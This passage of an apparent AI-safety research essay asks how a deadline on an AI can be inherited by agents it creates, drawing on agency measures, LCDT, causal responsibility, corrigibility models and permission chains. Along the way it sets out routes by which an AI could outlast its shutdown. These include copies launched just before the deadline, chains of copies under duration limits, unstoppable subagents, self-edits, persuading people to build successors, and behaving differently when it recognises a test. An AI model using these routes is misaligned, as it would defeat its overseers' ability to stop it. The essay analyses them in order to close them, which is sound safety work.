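The observer leans towards "agent" but isn't sure. A thermostat is a borderline case for much the same reason, since "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does.

The fixed script leaves its spending alone on all ten mornings, so M_d is again 1/36. This is the right action for the goal only on the five mornings when visits haven't fallen, so M_g drops to 1/2772 and P(agent) is about 0.01. But suppose the AI planned so well that leaving the spending alone was best on all ten mornings. M_g is then 1/11 and P(agent) is 0.77, the same as for the budget script, although the fixed script never checks the visits.

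Kenton and colleagues make this objection in general terms. The comparison depends only on what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that the comparison can't work well when there are very few possible behaviours, because no description could be shorter than a plain list of them.

The answer also depends on the observer, as Orseau and colleagues intended. If the museum's observer uses device descriptions that ignore visits, M_d for the well-planned script rises to 1/11 and the odds are even. In one of the grid experiments, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to another. An observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would have been nearly certain that the triangle was a device, while one who allowed for goal changes was nearly certain that it was an agent.

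The two tests disagree most sharply about trained networks. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that picks moves without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the description "it wants to win" is very short. The network therefore counts as an agent under the predictive test, but frozen policies like it usually fail the causal test.

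### A graded measure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a number, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. They take a goal U and work out how a system would behave at every level of competence at U, from the worst possible, through random choice, to perfection. They then pick the level that best predicts the real system and subtract the score of a random guess:

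MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(D) − ln(1/n))].

Here β is the level of competence, D stands for each decision the system makes, n is the number of options it had, and π_β(D) is the predicted probability of the option it took. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the maximum for one choice between two options. Random behaviour scores zero, as does any system that can't affect the goal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident.

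The poster has only one option, so n = 1 and its score is zero. Suppose each script has two options every morning, with equal stakes each time. The fixed script gets the maximum of 0.69 a morning if its purchase is right every morning, and zero if it is right on half of them. A language model that chooses correctly four mornings in five gets 0.19, less than a script that merely carries out a perfect plan.

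MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only under the conditions in which the system ran. They suggest measuring it after deliberate changes to the environment, as in the causal test, but leave this to future work. If half the test mornings required the opposite purchase, the fixed script would be right half the time and its score would fall to zero, whereas a language model that detected the change could keep its score.

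Another objection to the causal test is that it requires somebody to mark certain variables in advance as mechanisms, such as the chance of slipping on the ice, without defining what a mechanism is. The test therefore classifies the same mouse as an agent only if the model includes those variables. MEG avoids this problem, but its score still depends on which results the observer measures. Any system without randomness gets the maximum score if the observer measures its own actions. For example, the fixed script counts as perfectly goal-directed if the observer measures advertisements bought, so the observer has to measure visitors instead.

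According to one theorem about goal-directedness, a system that can affect Monday only through the state of the world on Saturday is at least as goal-directed towards Saturday's state as towards Monday's. An inspector therefore doesn't have to wait until Monday for evidence. But strong goal-directedness towards what happens by Friday evening doesn't show that the system's planning horizon ends then.

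### Tests on language models

A language model may score low because it can't do better or because it doesn't use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by inferring a model's abilities from subtasks and then checking whether it uses them on a larger task. For example, if an accurate estimate requires many measurements, a model that could take them but stops early is less goal-directed, while one that can't measure properly is only less capable. On this approach, the museum's language model wouldn't be rated less goal-directed for a morning when the figures were too hard for it to interpret.

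*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the causal test. It makes controlled changes to an agent's environment, gives the agent tasks with several goals, and probes the model's internal representations. Such probing could help distinguish a stored plan from a live decision when both produce the same behaviour. The distinction is easy to make for an ordinary script, because anyone who reads the fixed script's code can see that it never checks the number of visits.

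### Where the verdicts part

| | Causal test, maker excluded | Predictive test | Graded measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | Not an agent | Device, since physics predicts it better than a goal does | Zero |
| Fixed script | Not an agent | Device if its plan fits badly, borderline or agent if it fits well | Anything from zero to the maximum |
| Budget script | Not an agent | Borderline, leaning towards agent | High while spending more is the right response |
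| Language-model script | Agent, if the model can learn of the change | Agent | High if it chooses well |

The causal test seems the most useful of the three for a deadline, because an operator worries most about what a product will do when the weekend doesn't go as planned. If the bank refuses the museum's card on Saturday, the fixed script fails to buy its advertisement that morning and every morning after, while the language-model script may look for another way to pay. But the causal test is also the one under which the fixed script most clearly doesn't count as an agent, and so is allowed.

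### The fixed script as a stored plan

On Thursday the AI compares fifty advertisements, checks the weather forecast and works out the best purchase for each morning. It writes the purchases into a script and stops at its deadline, Friday at 18:00. The script doesn't adapt to anything when it runs on Saturday. But if the forecast holds, it makes the same purchases the AI would have made, because the AI decided on them before the deadline and left only the buying until afterwards.

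An AI that leaves a script instead of a copy of itself loses only the ability to use information that arrives after Friday. Suppose there are two options each morning, and the AI can predict the right one in advance with probability r. The script then chooses correctly a fraction r of the time, while a copy that sees the new figures might always choose correctly. If r = 0.95, the copy is hardly worth starting. So a rule that forbids agents but allows scripts restricts the AI less when the future is more predictable.

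The AI can make the script even more like an agent by adding conditions, such as buying a radio spot if it rains. Ten yes-or-no observations have 1,024 combinations, and the script could include an instruction for each. One instruction might be to buy nothing if visits fell after spending rose. The script would then stop buying advertisements when they began to lose visitors, so it would arguably pass the causal test for that change but fail it for changes the AI hadn't foreseen. Whether the script counts as an agent then depends on which changes the experimenter tries.

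The poster is also a stored decision, since the AI chose its wording before Friday. But the script, unlike the poster, takes new actions after the deadline and spends the museum's money on them. That is a good reason to apply the deadline to the script, whether or not it is an agent. Agency matters more for how closely somebody has to watch the product, because a product that adapts can go beyond what its maker planned and get around attempts to stop it.

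### LCDT

Some designs make an AI's foresight depend on a definition of agency. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes one called "lonely causal decision theory" (LCDT), which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger helped to develop. An ordinary causal decision-maker picks an action by tracing its effects through a diagram of causes. An LCDT agent first cuts every link that leads into another agent's decision, or into a later decision of its own, and replaces it with a fixed guess about what that agent will do. It then chooses in the ordinary way. Because it treats its overseers' decisions as beyond its influence, it has nothing to gain by deceiving them. Any misbehaviour should therefore happen openly in training, where people can correct it.

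LCDT excludes any effect that passes through an agent, whenever it occurs, whereas a planning horizon excludes everything after a certain date. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* accepts that an AI using LCDT could start a paperclip factory as part of a long-term plan, as long as no other agent stands between its actions and the result, and that it would see no point in asking a person to open a door. Such an AI would be useless for promoting an exhibition, since visitors are agents and it would assume that no poster could change what they do.

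Suppose the museum instead asks the AI to keep a gallery at a steady temperature. If its model of the world classifies thermostats as agents, the AI has no reason to adjust one. Otherwise, it may set one up to run for years. The causal test would not count the thermostat as an agent, and the predictive test makes it a borderline case.

The design takes these marks as given, and its guarantees do not hold without them. An AI that models a person as a collection of parts, none of which is an agent, has no reason to avoid deceiving her. One suggested remedy is to have the AI imitate how people attribute goals. People tend to see agents where there are none, so the AI would err on the safe side.

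One reader objected to LCDT by imagining an AI that can burn a kite while somebody is flying it. LCDT requires the AI to assume that its choice doesn't affect what the person does next, so it has to expect her to keep steering a kite that no longer exists. Hubinger accepted the contradiction because he wanted the AI to predict what a group of simulated human advisers would do, and he thought it could still do that. Another objection was that the AI could swap the wires behind two buttons without influencing which one a person presses. The objector granted that the AI would have no reason to hide the swap, but pointed out that training would then remove only the swaps that people noticed. A defender replied that LCDT is meant only to make such behaviour visible, and that dealing with it is a separate problem.

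The objection most closely related to the inheritance rule is that the AI may create agents by accident. A detailed simulation of a person, for example, may contain parts that are agents. LCDT gives the AI no reason to try to create these agents or to avoid creating them, because it ignores whatever the AI could bring about through them. A defender of LCDT agreed that agents inside the simulation were a real concern. The objector doubted that any AI could be completely indifferent to influencing agents and still reliably avoid making new ones.

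## When did the AI create it?

Even if everyone agrees that a program running at the museum on Saturday is an agent, the Friday deadline applies to it only if the museum's AI created it. The AI might have started the program itself, written a fifth of its code, or merely sold enough tickets for the museum to buy it from someone else.

### Would it exist anyway?

The simplest test is whether the later agent would exist if the AI had not acted. Lawyers call this the *but-for test*. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where people sue for harm done to them. The test gives the right answer when the AI starts a copy of itself on Thursday and nobody else planned to start one.

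Asking whether the copy would have run without the AI gives the wrong answer when somebody else would have done the same thing. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match. Either alone would have started the fire, so by this test neither caused it. Suppose two AIs both have to stop on Friday, and each schedules a copy to start at 17:00 unless one is already running. If either AI were removed, the copy would still run on Saturday, so by this test it has no creator and no deadline.

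A copy can be described so narrowly, as *this particular* copy started from this particular account, that it would not exist without the AI that started it. But descriptions that narrow also make the AI the creator of things it hardly affected. If the AI delays a technician with a question, and he therefore starts his own assistant at 17:32 instead of 17:30, the assistant that began at 17:32 would not exist without the question.

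The test is also too broad when nobody manipulates the descriptions. If the exhibition does well and the museum spends the proceeds on a booking system in the spring, the test counts that system as the AI's creation, because it would not exist without the AI's promotion. The inheritance rule would then require the system to stop by a date months before the museum bought it.

### Causes and shares

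Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, fixed the first fault in the but-for test by counting an act as a cause, roughly, if the result would have depended on it in some suitably altered situation. Without the arsonist's match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. The match is a cause by the same reasoning.

Another of Halpern's examples shows why the altered situations must be restricted. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle shattered would have depended on Billy's throw, which seems to make Billy a cause too. The definition therefore adds a check that removes Suzy's throw but holds fixed any chosen part of what actually happened between Billy's throw and the bottle, such as the fact that his rock never hit it. With that fact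 held fixed, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws, so his throw is not a cause. In the same way, the AI whose copy started at the museum is a cause of that copy, but the AI whose scheduled start came when a copy was already running is not.

This works only if the description of the case includes the right details. If it records who threw and whether the bottle broke, but not whose rock hit, it doesn't distinguish Suzy from Billy, and both count as causes. Halpern considers this dependence on the description an advantage, because people can then argue about which description is better. With a deadline, somebody has to settle the description before the AI acts, since afterwards each party could choose the one that suits it.

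A well-chosen description also helps with the booking system. The law distinguishes causes from background conditions, such as the oxygen a forest fire needs, and Halpern suggests treating conditions as assumptions of the model, so that they are never listed as causes. The museum could treat its general income as a condition, but it would have to be careful, because an AI that wanted a successor could then transfer money to whoever was going to build one without the transfer counting as a cause.

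Several causes may contribute to one result, and Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each a *degree of responsibility*:

share = 1/(k + 1).

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on this one alone. Anything that is not a cause gets a share of zero. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. One voter changing sides would not change the result. If five others had already changed sides, the vote would stand at 6 to 5 and the voter would be decisive, so k = 5 and the share is 1/6. If the election ends 6 to 5 instead, each of the six winning voters is already decisive, so k = 0 and each has a share of 1. The shares need not add up to 1, because they measure how close each voter came to being decisive. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), people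 allocate responsibility in much the same way, at least qualitatively.

The formula also works when several AIs each write part of a new agent. If n AIs write interchangeable parts and the agent needs any m of those parts, one AI's part becomes essential only after n − m others drop out, so each AI's share is 1/(n − m + 1).

| How the AIs divide the work | k | Each AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Five write one part each, and the agent needs all five | 0 | 1 |
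| Ten write two interchangeable versions of each of five parts | 1 | 1/2 |
| Eleven write interchangeable parts, and the agent needs any six | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1,001 write interchangeable parts, and the agent needs any 501 | 500 | 1/501 |

Dividing the work into necessary parts therefore does not exempt anyone from the rule, since each of the five AIs in the first row is as responsible as if it had built the whole agent. Adding spares does reduce each AI's share of responsibility. If the rule covered only creators with a share above 1/4, eleven AIs could build an agent together and the rule would cover none of them.

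The museum can partly prevent this by recording which parts the finished agent actually uses. Whoever wrote an unused spare is like Billy and is not a cause, while whoever wrote the part in use is like Suzy, whose share is disputed. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1 if the calculation may include a case where Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if his perfect aim rules that case out.

The remaining option is to count every cause, however small its share. But a share depends on whether the agent could have done without the contribution, and takes no account of its size. An AI that wrote one necessary line has a share of 1. The rule then applies to each creator separately, so an agent with creators c₁, c₂ and so on must stop by the earliest of their deadlines:

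D(x) ≤ min(D(c₁), D(c₂), …).

If the museum's AI corrects one essential line in a booking system that other programs are building for next year, the booking system has to stop on Friday at 18:00. That seems absurd, and an AI that disliked the booking system could correct a line on purpose to make it stop.

### Did the AI aim at it?

The corrected line seems to differ from a copy in that the AI started the copy so that something would carry on its work. Under an intention test, a later agent is a successor only if the AI acted in order to bring it about, whether as an end or as a means. Under this test, the booking system keeps running, and so does the system that the museum buys with the ticket money.

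Intention can't be enough by itself. An AI might write to the director urging her to buy a new assistant after she had signed the contract. The AI intended to bring about the assistant but had no effect on whether the assistant exists. So the intention test has to be used together with a causal test.

More seriously, the intention test misses by-products, such as the advertising script that an AI with a short planning horizon leaves running out of indifference. The AI wanted the script only for the tickets it would sell by Friday, so under the test nobody is in breach when the script spends the museum's money on Saturday.

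The AI's reasons may also be hard to find out. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, had to decide whether to rely on intentions when they formalised corrigibility. The original account of corrigibility refers partly to intentions, for instance in requiring that an AI not *attempt* to deceive its programmers. They grant the appeal of such definitions but define their own version by what the AI does and what follows, since people can test that without access to the AI's internals and without assuming that it was built to maximise anything. An inspector at the museum could get some evidence of the AI's reasons by telling a test version that nothing will run over the weekend and seeing whether it still sets up the same script. However, an AI that recognised the experiment could behave differently in it.

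Chockler and Halpern offer a measure between causation and intention called *degree of blame*. It is the share of responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, exactly one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

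The AI can be blamed for the forgotten script even if it never wanted Saturday's purchases. Suppose it believes there is a 90% chance that nobody will switch the script off before Saturday, in which case it would be fully responsible for that day's purchases. Its blame is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Chockler and Halpern also allow the calculation to use what somebody *should* have known. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His blame is zero given what he believed, but high given what he would have believed if he had read the literature and checked. With this version, an inspector only has to establish what a competent AI would have foreseen, which is much easier than establishing what this AI believed.

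The AI's blame depends on how the inspector describes the result. Suppose the AI publishes instructions for starting a copy of itself, and each of 1,000 readers independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of following them. Its blame for any given reader's copy is 0.001, which looks negligible. But the chance that at least one reader follows the instructions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, so its blame for at least one copy existing on Saturday is 0.63. The larger number is surely the one that matters for a deadline, because it makes no difference to the museum which reader started the copy.

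### Can the AI still direct it?

A control test depends on whether the AI can direct the later agent now, regardless of the agent's history. People can check this by looking at who holds the passwords and whose messages the agent acts on. The test also covers a helper that the AI took over but didn't build.

This test for successors fails because an AI can give up control early, as Armstrong's robot did. A simulation by Koen Holtman, an independent researcher, shows a further difficulty. In Holtman (2019), *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, an agent runs a car factory where people can press a button to end the production of petrol cars. The agent can add a second petrol car assembly line, run by a sub-agent. It can choose, at the same price, between a sub-agent that stops when the main agent sends it a stop signal and one that can't process the signal and keeps building petrol cars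 regardless.

Under the control test, only the sub-agent that obeys the signal belongs to the main agent. The rule doesn't cover the sub-agent that nobody can stop, even though that is the one the people at the factory have reason to worry about.

It would be better to ask whether the AI, while it had control, settled what the later agent would do. This test covers both of Holtman's sub-agents, the advertising script, and a copy that leaves the AI's control at 17:59. It is less clear for an agent whose maker left its goals open. If the AI starts a copy on Friday and lets an employee choose its task on Saturday morning, the AI decided that the agent would exist but not what it would do.

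### The engine factory

Holtman's factory also shows what happens when a designer doesn't identify sub-agents at all. The main agent earns 2 for each petrol car made before people press the button and −2 for each one made afterwards. An electric car is always worth 1. Holtman first adds a correction that stops the agent from lobbying for an earlier or later button press. With this correction alone, the agent doesn't care which sub-agent it builds, because it plans as if nobody will ever press the button.

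He then adds a second term. For each state of the world, it asks how well an agent with the after-button rewards would do if it took over there, and it imposes a penalty of 10,000 if the total would be below 5. Each line makes ten cars per step. Beside an unstoppable petrol line, the best that such an agent could do is build ten electric cars of its own, for a reward of

10 × 1 + 10 × (−2) = −10

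per step. The total falls below 5, the penalty applies, and the main agent chooses the sub-agent that it can stop. Nothing in the calculation mentions sub-agents. The unstoppable line gives itself away through the cars it makes.

If the sub-agent makes petrol engines instead of finished cars, the total reward stays at +10 per step even when the engine line can't be stopped, because the rewards count only finished cars. None of the agents in Holtman's simulations has any reason to give that line a stop function, so it could keep making engines forever after the people had decided against petrol cars. A museum that penalised its AI for advertisements bought after 18:00 on Friday would have the same gap, because the AI would not be penalised for a program that spent the weekend writing advertisements without buying any.

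Holtman considers closing the gap with a direct penalty for any sub-agent that can't be stopped. He warns that the designer would then have to define both "sub-agent originally created by the agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. The word "originally" implies that the test depends on a sub-agent's history rather than on who controls it now, but it doesn't specify which kind of history counts. His mathematical model doesn't settle this, because it deliberately treats agents, sub-agents, people, institutions and falling apples alike, as physical processes that together determine what happens next. To illustrate the difficulty of defining "stopped", he gives the example of a hobby club that the agent founded and that people have come to enjoy. He doesn't develop the direct penalty and relies instead on an argument that capable agents will usually want sub-agents they can stop.

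### Subagents inside the definition of shutdown

Carey and Everitt put the sub-agents into the definition of shutdown itself. Their model has five main variables, each of which can affect the next:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

- D₁ is what the AI does before anyone asks it to stop.
- H is the human's request, with H = 0 for "shut down".
- D₂ is what the AI does in response.
- S records whether the AI "(and any subagents)" has shut down, with S = 0 if so.
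- U is how good the outcome is for the human.

Earlier models tended to treat the AI's decision to obey and the shutdown as a single event. Carey and Everitt separate the decision (D₂) from the shutdown (S) because an AI may obey and still be unable to bring about a shutdown if, at D₁, it created subagents that nobody can correct. They call an AI *obedient* if setting H to 0 guarantees S = 0, even in situations where the human would not have requested shutdown. They also require the AI to ensure that the human asks for shutdown when it is needed, and to keep shutdown from doing harm on balance, so that it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable. They prove that an AI meeting all three requirements leaves the human, on average, no worse off than a neutral outcome would.

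When an AI has a deadline, the set time replaces the human's request as the signal to stop. D₁ is everything the museum's AI does up to Friday evening, D₂ is its decision to stop at 18:00, and S is whether everything that should have stopped has stopped. If the AI starts a copy at 17:59 and then stops itself at 18:00, it makes the right decision at D₂, but S is still a failure because the copy is running.

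The model explains why some designs build obedient helpers and others don't. Under utility indifference, the method that pays an AI compensation when somebody presses its button, the guarantee holds only if the AI will still be able to obey after whatever first step best serves its normal goal. Nothing stops that first step from being the creation of an uncontrollable subagent. A later method, *causal indifference*, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, makes the AI maximise

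E[Rᴺ | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)].

Rᴺ is the reward for normal work and Rˢ is a penalty of k if S fails. The "do" means the AI treats the request as if it were set from outside, so it gains nothing by influencing the request but has to prepare for both possibilities. Suppose a copy that ignores stop requests earns 100 in normal work, while one that obeys them earns 99 because it takes slightly more effort to set up. With k = 50, the first is worth 100 − 50 = 50 and the second 99 + 0 = 99, so the AI builds the obedient copy.

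This result depends entirely on the words in the brackets. If S recorded only whether the original AI had shut down, the disobedient copy would carry no penalty, the totals would be 100 and 99, and the AI would build the disobedient copy. The same happens if the copy is a subagent but the person who computes S doesn't recognise it as one. Carey and Everitt therefore satisfy the old requirement that subagents obey shutdown commands by assuming that somebody can tell which things are subagents. They acknowledge the difficulty, writing that "just pull the plug" works for simple systems but may achieve nothing when a system has outsourced its work. Ideally, they write, the agent should stop influencing the world after shutdown and hand control back responsibly. Taken literally, the requirement to stop influencing the world would mean that the museum's posters had to be taken down by 18:00.

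### An AI that edits itself

An AI can also rewrite its own code instead of building a separate agent. If it changes its stopping time from Friday to Sunday, one could describe it as the same AI breaking its deadline or as a new AI that the old one created. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, treat modifying oneself and creating a new agent as the same kind of choice. They model self-modification using agents that will approve building other agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that each generation repeats the last like a tile in a pattern.

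An agent deciding whether to approve a future program has to predict what the program will do, whether it will run in a new machine or in the agent's own, so the two cases can be treated alike. The same obstacle arises in both. Imagine an agent that takes an action only if it can prove, in some logical system T, that the action serves its goal, and that wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule. It doesn't know in advance which action the successor will choose, so it needs a general assurance that whatever T proves about such actions is true. By *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P", then T can already prove P. A consistent T therefore can't supply the general assurance. The agent could safely approve a successor with a weaker system than T, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one, and so on. Yudkowsky and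 Herreshoff found technical ways around this that they regarded as a partial answer. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results for agents that weigh probabilities and so don't meet the obstacle in this form.

Treating an edit as equivalent to creation closes a loophole in the inheritance rule. Without this equivalence, an AI that may not start a longer-lived successor could turn itself into one, and an AI that may not edit itself could start an edited copy. If an edit counts as creation, the version that stops on Sunday is a successor of the version that had to stop on Friday, and D(x) ≤ D(c) forbids it. Every small change then produces a successor, even a note that the AI adds to its own memory. This does no harm, since the new version complies as long as it keeps the Friday deadline, which stays in place unless something removes it.

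Research on tiling is mostly about whether an agent would choose to preserve some property of itself, and an agent is unlikely to choose to preserve a deadline. If the museum scores the AI by Monday's visitors, the AI has good reason to give its next version the same goal, but it also has a reason to leave out the Friday deadline. Later versions therefore tend to inherit the goal, but the deadline has to be imposed on them.

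The equivalence also doesn't define creation. When Soares (2014) carried one of these results over to diagrams of cause and effect in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, he had to ask what it means for one agent to construct another there. An AI that edits itself is an easy case under almost any definition, because the same program is there before and after the change.

### Acting through somebody else

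Criminal courts have long had to decide who did something when one person acted through another. Two doctrines of English law apply to the museum's AI, though only by analogy, since no court would try it.

Under the doctrine of *innocent agency*, a person who gets someone else to carry out a crime counts as having carried it out themselves if the other person is too young to be responsible or doesn't know what is going on. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of poison and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder even though she had never involved the boy.

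Under the doctrine of *intervening acts*, a later person's free, deliberate and informed choice usually breaks the chain of causation and makes that person responsible for the result. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the man who died was an adult who had chosen freely and knew what he was doing, even though the supplier might well have been a cause of the death under the but-for test.

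Suppose the AI sends an employee a file and tells her it updates the printers, and she opens it and starts a copy of the AI. She is an innocent agent, so the AI created the copy. If the AI instead sends her an honest guide to starting a copy, and she knows about the deadline and decides to go ahead, her choice breaks the chain of causation and she created the copy. This agrees with most people's sense of the two cases, and an inspector can investigate what the employee knew and whether she was free to refuse.

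It also leaves a large gap, because an AI could get its successor by honestly persuading people to create it. Criminal law fills the same gap with separate offences, so someone who encourages a crime may be guilty even though another person freely commits it. An inheritance rule could likewise forbid an AI from asking for a successor as well as from creating one.

The doctrine of intervening acts is hard to apply when the intermediary is another AI. Suppose the museum's AI starts a copy on Friday afternoon, and the copy then starts a third program that runs all weekend. If the copy's decision could be free, deliberate and informed, it would break the causal chain from the first AI to the third program, and the more capable the copy was, the more easily the first AI would avoid counting as the third program's creator. The mother's case is a better analogy. The law doesn't hold software criminally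 responsible, so the copy would count as an instrument however capable it was, and the chain would stay intact.

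## Copies, subagents and scheduled scripts

When the museum's AI starts a copy of itself, few people would deny that the copy is an agent or that the AI created it. The remaining question is whether the copy runs past the deadline, which a computer can often check because operating systems record which programs are running and what started them. The result still depends on how and where the deadline was recorded.

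### Perfect copies

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training AIs to care how well things go over any given running time, but not how long they run. Such an agent, which he calls *neutral*, wouldn't give up anything to delay its own shutdown, but it might create subagents that would. Thornley grants that it is hard to ensure that an agent always prefers subagents people can shut down, but he thinks the ease of copying helps. The agent only has to copy and paste its parameters to make a perfect copy, which will be as neutral as the original. To make an equally capable copy that resists shutdown, it would have to change the parameters, probably by training, and would then have its own problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants. People could watch for that kind of training more easily than for every possible form of resistance. A neutral agent also wouldn't give up anything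 to keep its creation of subagents secret, so people would probably notice it.

This is a reasonable argument about dispositions, but a deadline also depends on when the clock starts. Suppose the museum limits its AI to 24 hours of running, and every copy inherits exactly that limit. The AI starts at hour 0 and starts a copy at hour 23. The copy runs until hour 47, but at hour 46 it starts another. Copy number k starts at hour 23k and ends at hour

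23k + 24,

so the tenth copy ends at hour 254, more than ten days after the AI began. Each copy has obeyed its limit, and none has a longer limit than the copy before it. The chain continues because the copies are perfect.

Now suppose the museum writes the limit as a clock time, hour 24. The first copy starts at hour 23 and has one hour to run, so it never reaches the point at which it would start another. If it started one early, that copy would have to stop at hour 24 too. The inheritance rule, D(x) ≤ D(c), therefore works only if D is a moment. If somebody reads it as a length of time, the rule permits the whole chain. A limit on duration can work if each creator hands on no more than the time it has left:

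start(x) + duration(x) ≤ D(c).

In software engineering, *timeout propagation* means that a program with ten minutes left gives any program it calls at most ten minutes. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the reliability features of its framework for running agents on small language models.

Clock times can also go wrong, because the same time means different moments in different time zones. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as documented on 12 November 2026. Tasks that a user schedules within a session follow the local time zone, but the usual schedule format for tasks in Anthropic's cloud follows UTC unless the user specifies another zone. For a museum in London in July, 18:00 UTC is 19:00 local time, so a helper in the cloud would get an extra hour.

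The parameters also don't contain the deadline, "Friday 18:00", which the AI read in the museum's instructions. A copy made from the parameters alone would be just as willing to obey a deadline but would have no information about this one. In Claude Code, a *fork* inherits the entire conversation, including any deadline the user mentioned. An ordinary subagent receives a task description and the project's standing instructions, but not the earlier conversation, so it gets the deadline only if its parent repeats it or somebody has put it in the standing instructions.

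### Handing over to a new instance

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When the window is nearly full, an agent with a long task can continue by starting another agent and handing everything over to it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness as a Language*, built a framework called JAZ whose agents work by writing and running Python code. When an agent's context window is 70% full, JAZ instructs it to delegate all remaining work to a subagent and provides a code template that passes on the original instructions, the complete history, a summary of progress and the next steps. The researchers tested JAZ on a sequence of 1,284 tasks from a simulated student's semester, many of which depend on something the agent read long before. One run reached an exam question near the end after 69 handovers. The agent searched the history it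 had inherited, found the relevant lecture from 497 tasks earlier, and answered correctly.

To an observer, the chain of 70 agents, each of which created the next, looked like a single student taking a course. The inheritance rule therefore has to apply at every handover. JAZ normally stops code after 30 seconds, but the template includes an instruction for the agent to raise that limit to 86,400 seconds (24 hours) so that the subagent isn't cut off. Each agent therefore allows its replacement a new 24 hours.

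Whether those hours add up depends on whether the older agent waits or exits after the handover. In JAZ it waits for the subagent's result, so each agent runs inside the call that started it. The outermost limit started first, so it should run out first and end everything inside it, provided that stopping a piece of code also stops the agents it is waiting for. If each agent exited after the handover, the earlier limits would no longer apply, and 69 handovers could last 69 days.

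A deadline can also get lost when one agent passes instructions to another. Li and colleagues tested a comparison version in which an agent had to copy out its instructions for its subagent instead of passing them on as a stored object. After dozens of handovers, the instructions no longer included the warning that the exam was about fictional material, or the directions for keeping a history. The agent answered the exam question from general knowledge and got it wrong. On tasks that required distant recall, this version passed 32%, compared with 70% for the version that passed everything on intact. A stopping time in the museum's instructions could disappear in the same way, without any agent deciding to ignore it.

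JAZ also lets a programmer attach a limit to a block of the program, so the limit doesn't depend on agents copying it. If a block has a five-dollar budget, all the agents started inside it share the five dollars, however many levels down they are. The built-in limits that Li and colleagues list cover things like cost, number of steps and depth of nesting, but programmers can write their own. A date attached to a block would serve as the inheritance rule, and the framework would enforce it.

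A shared deadline restricts copies much less than a shared budget does. Ten copies sharing five dollars have only fifty cents each, but all ten can work until the deadline. The inheritance rule permits an AI that must stop at 18:00 to start a hundred copies at 17:00 and get a hundred hours of work done by the deadline.

### Permissions that expire

Another approach puts the time limit on what an agent is permitted to do. In the security architecture that Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes for companies, every permission has a *time to live*, after which the system removes it. When an agent delegates to a helper, the system adds a link to a chain, recording who received which permissions, when, and for how long. Each new link must satisfy two conditions:

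Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ and τᵢ₊₁ ≤ τᵢ.

Kᵢ is the set of permissions at link i, and τᵢ is their time to live. A helper therefore never gets a permission its maker lacked, or a longer time to live than its maker had. The system treats a policy that would grant more as malformed and doesn't evaluate it. Every time to live must be finite, so for long-running work a controller must renew the permission at intervals, and the system records each renewal.

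Tallam defines the time to live as a duration, so the second condition alone has the same gap as the copies with a 24-hour limit. Suppose the museum's AI delegates to a helper and the helper delegates to a second helper:

| Link | Granted | Time to live | Expires by its own clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum to AI | Thursday 18:00 | 24 hours | Friday 18:00 |
| AI to helper | Friday 12:00 | 24 hours | Saturday 12:00 |
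| Helper to second helper | Friday 17:00 | 20 hours | Saturday 13:00 |

The times to live are 24, 24 and 20 hours, so every link satisfies the condition, yet both helpers hold permissions that last into Saturday. The architecture closes this gap when somebody tries to use a permission. Before each action, the system removes expired permissions from every link and keeps only those that all the links still have in common:

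K* = K′₀ ∩ K′₁ ∩ K′₂,

where K′ᵢ is the part of Kᵢ that hasn't expired. At 17:30 on Friday, all three links contain the permission to buy advertising, so the second helper may buy an advertisement. At 18:01 the museum's grant to the AI has expired, and K* no longer contains the permission. The system refuses the purchase, although the second helper's own permission has almost 19 hours left. If tᵢ is the time of each grant, the whole chain effectively expires at

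min over i of (tᵢ + τᵢ),

which is the inheritance rule in clock time.

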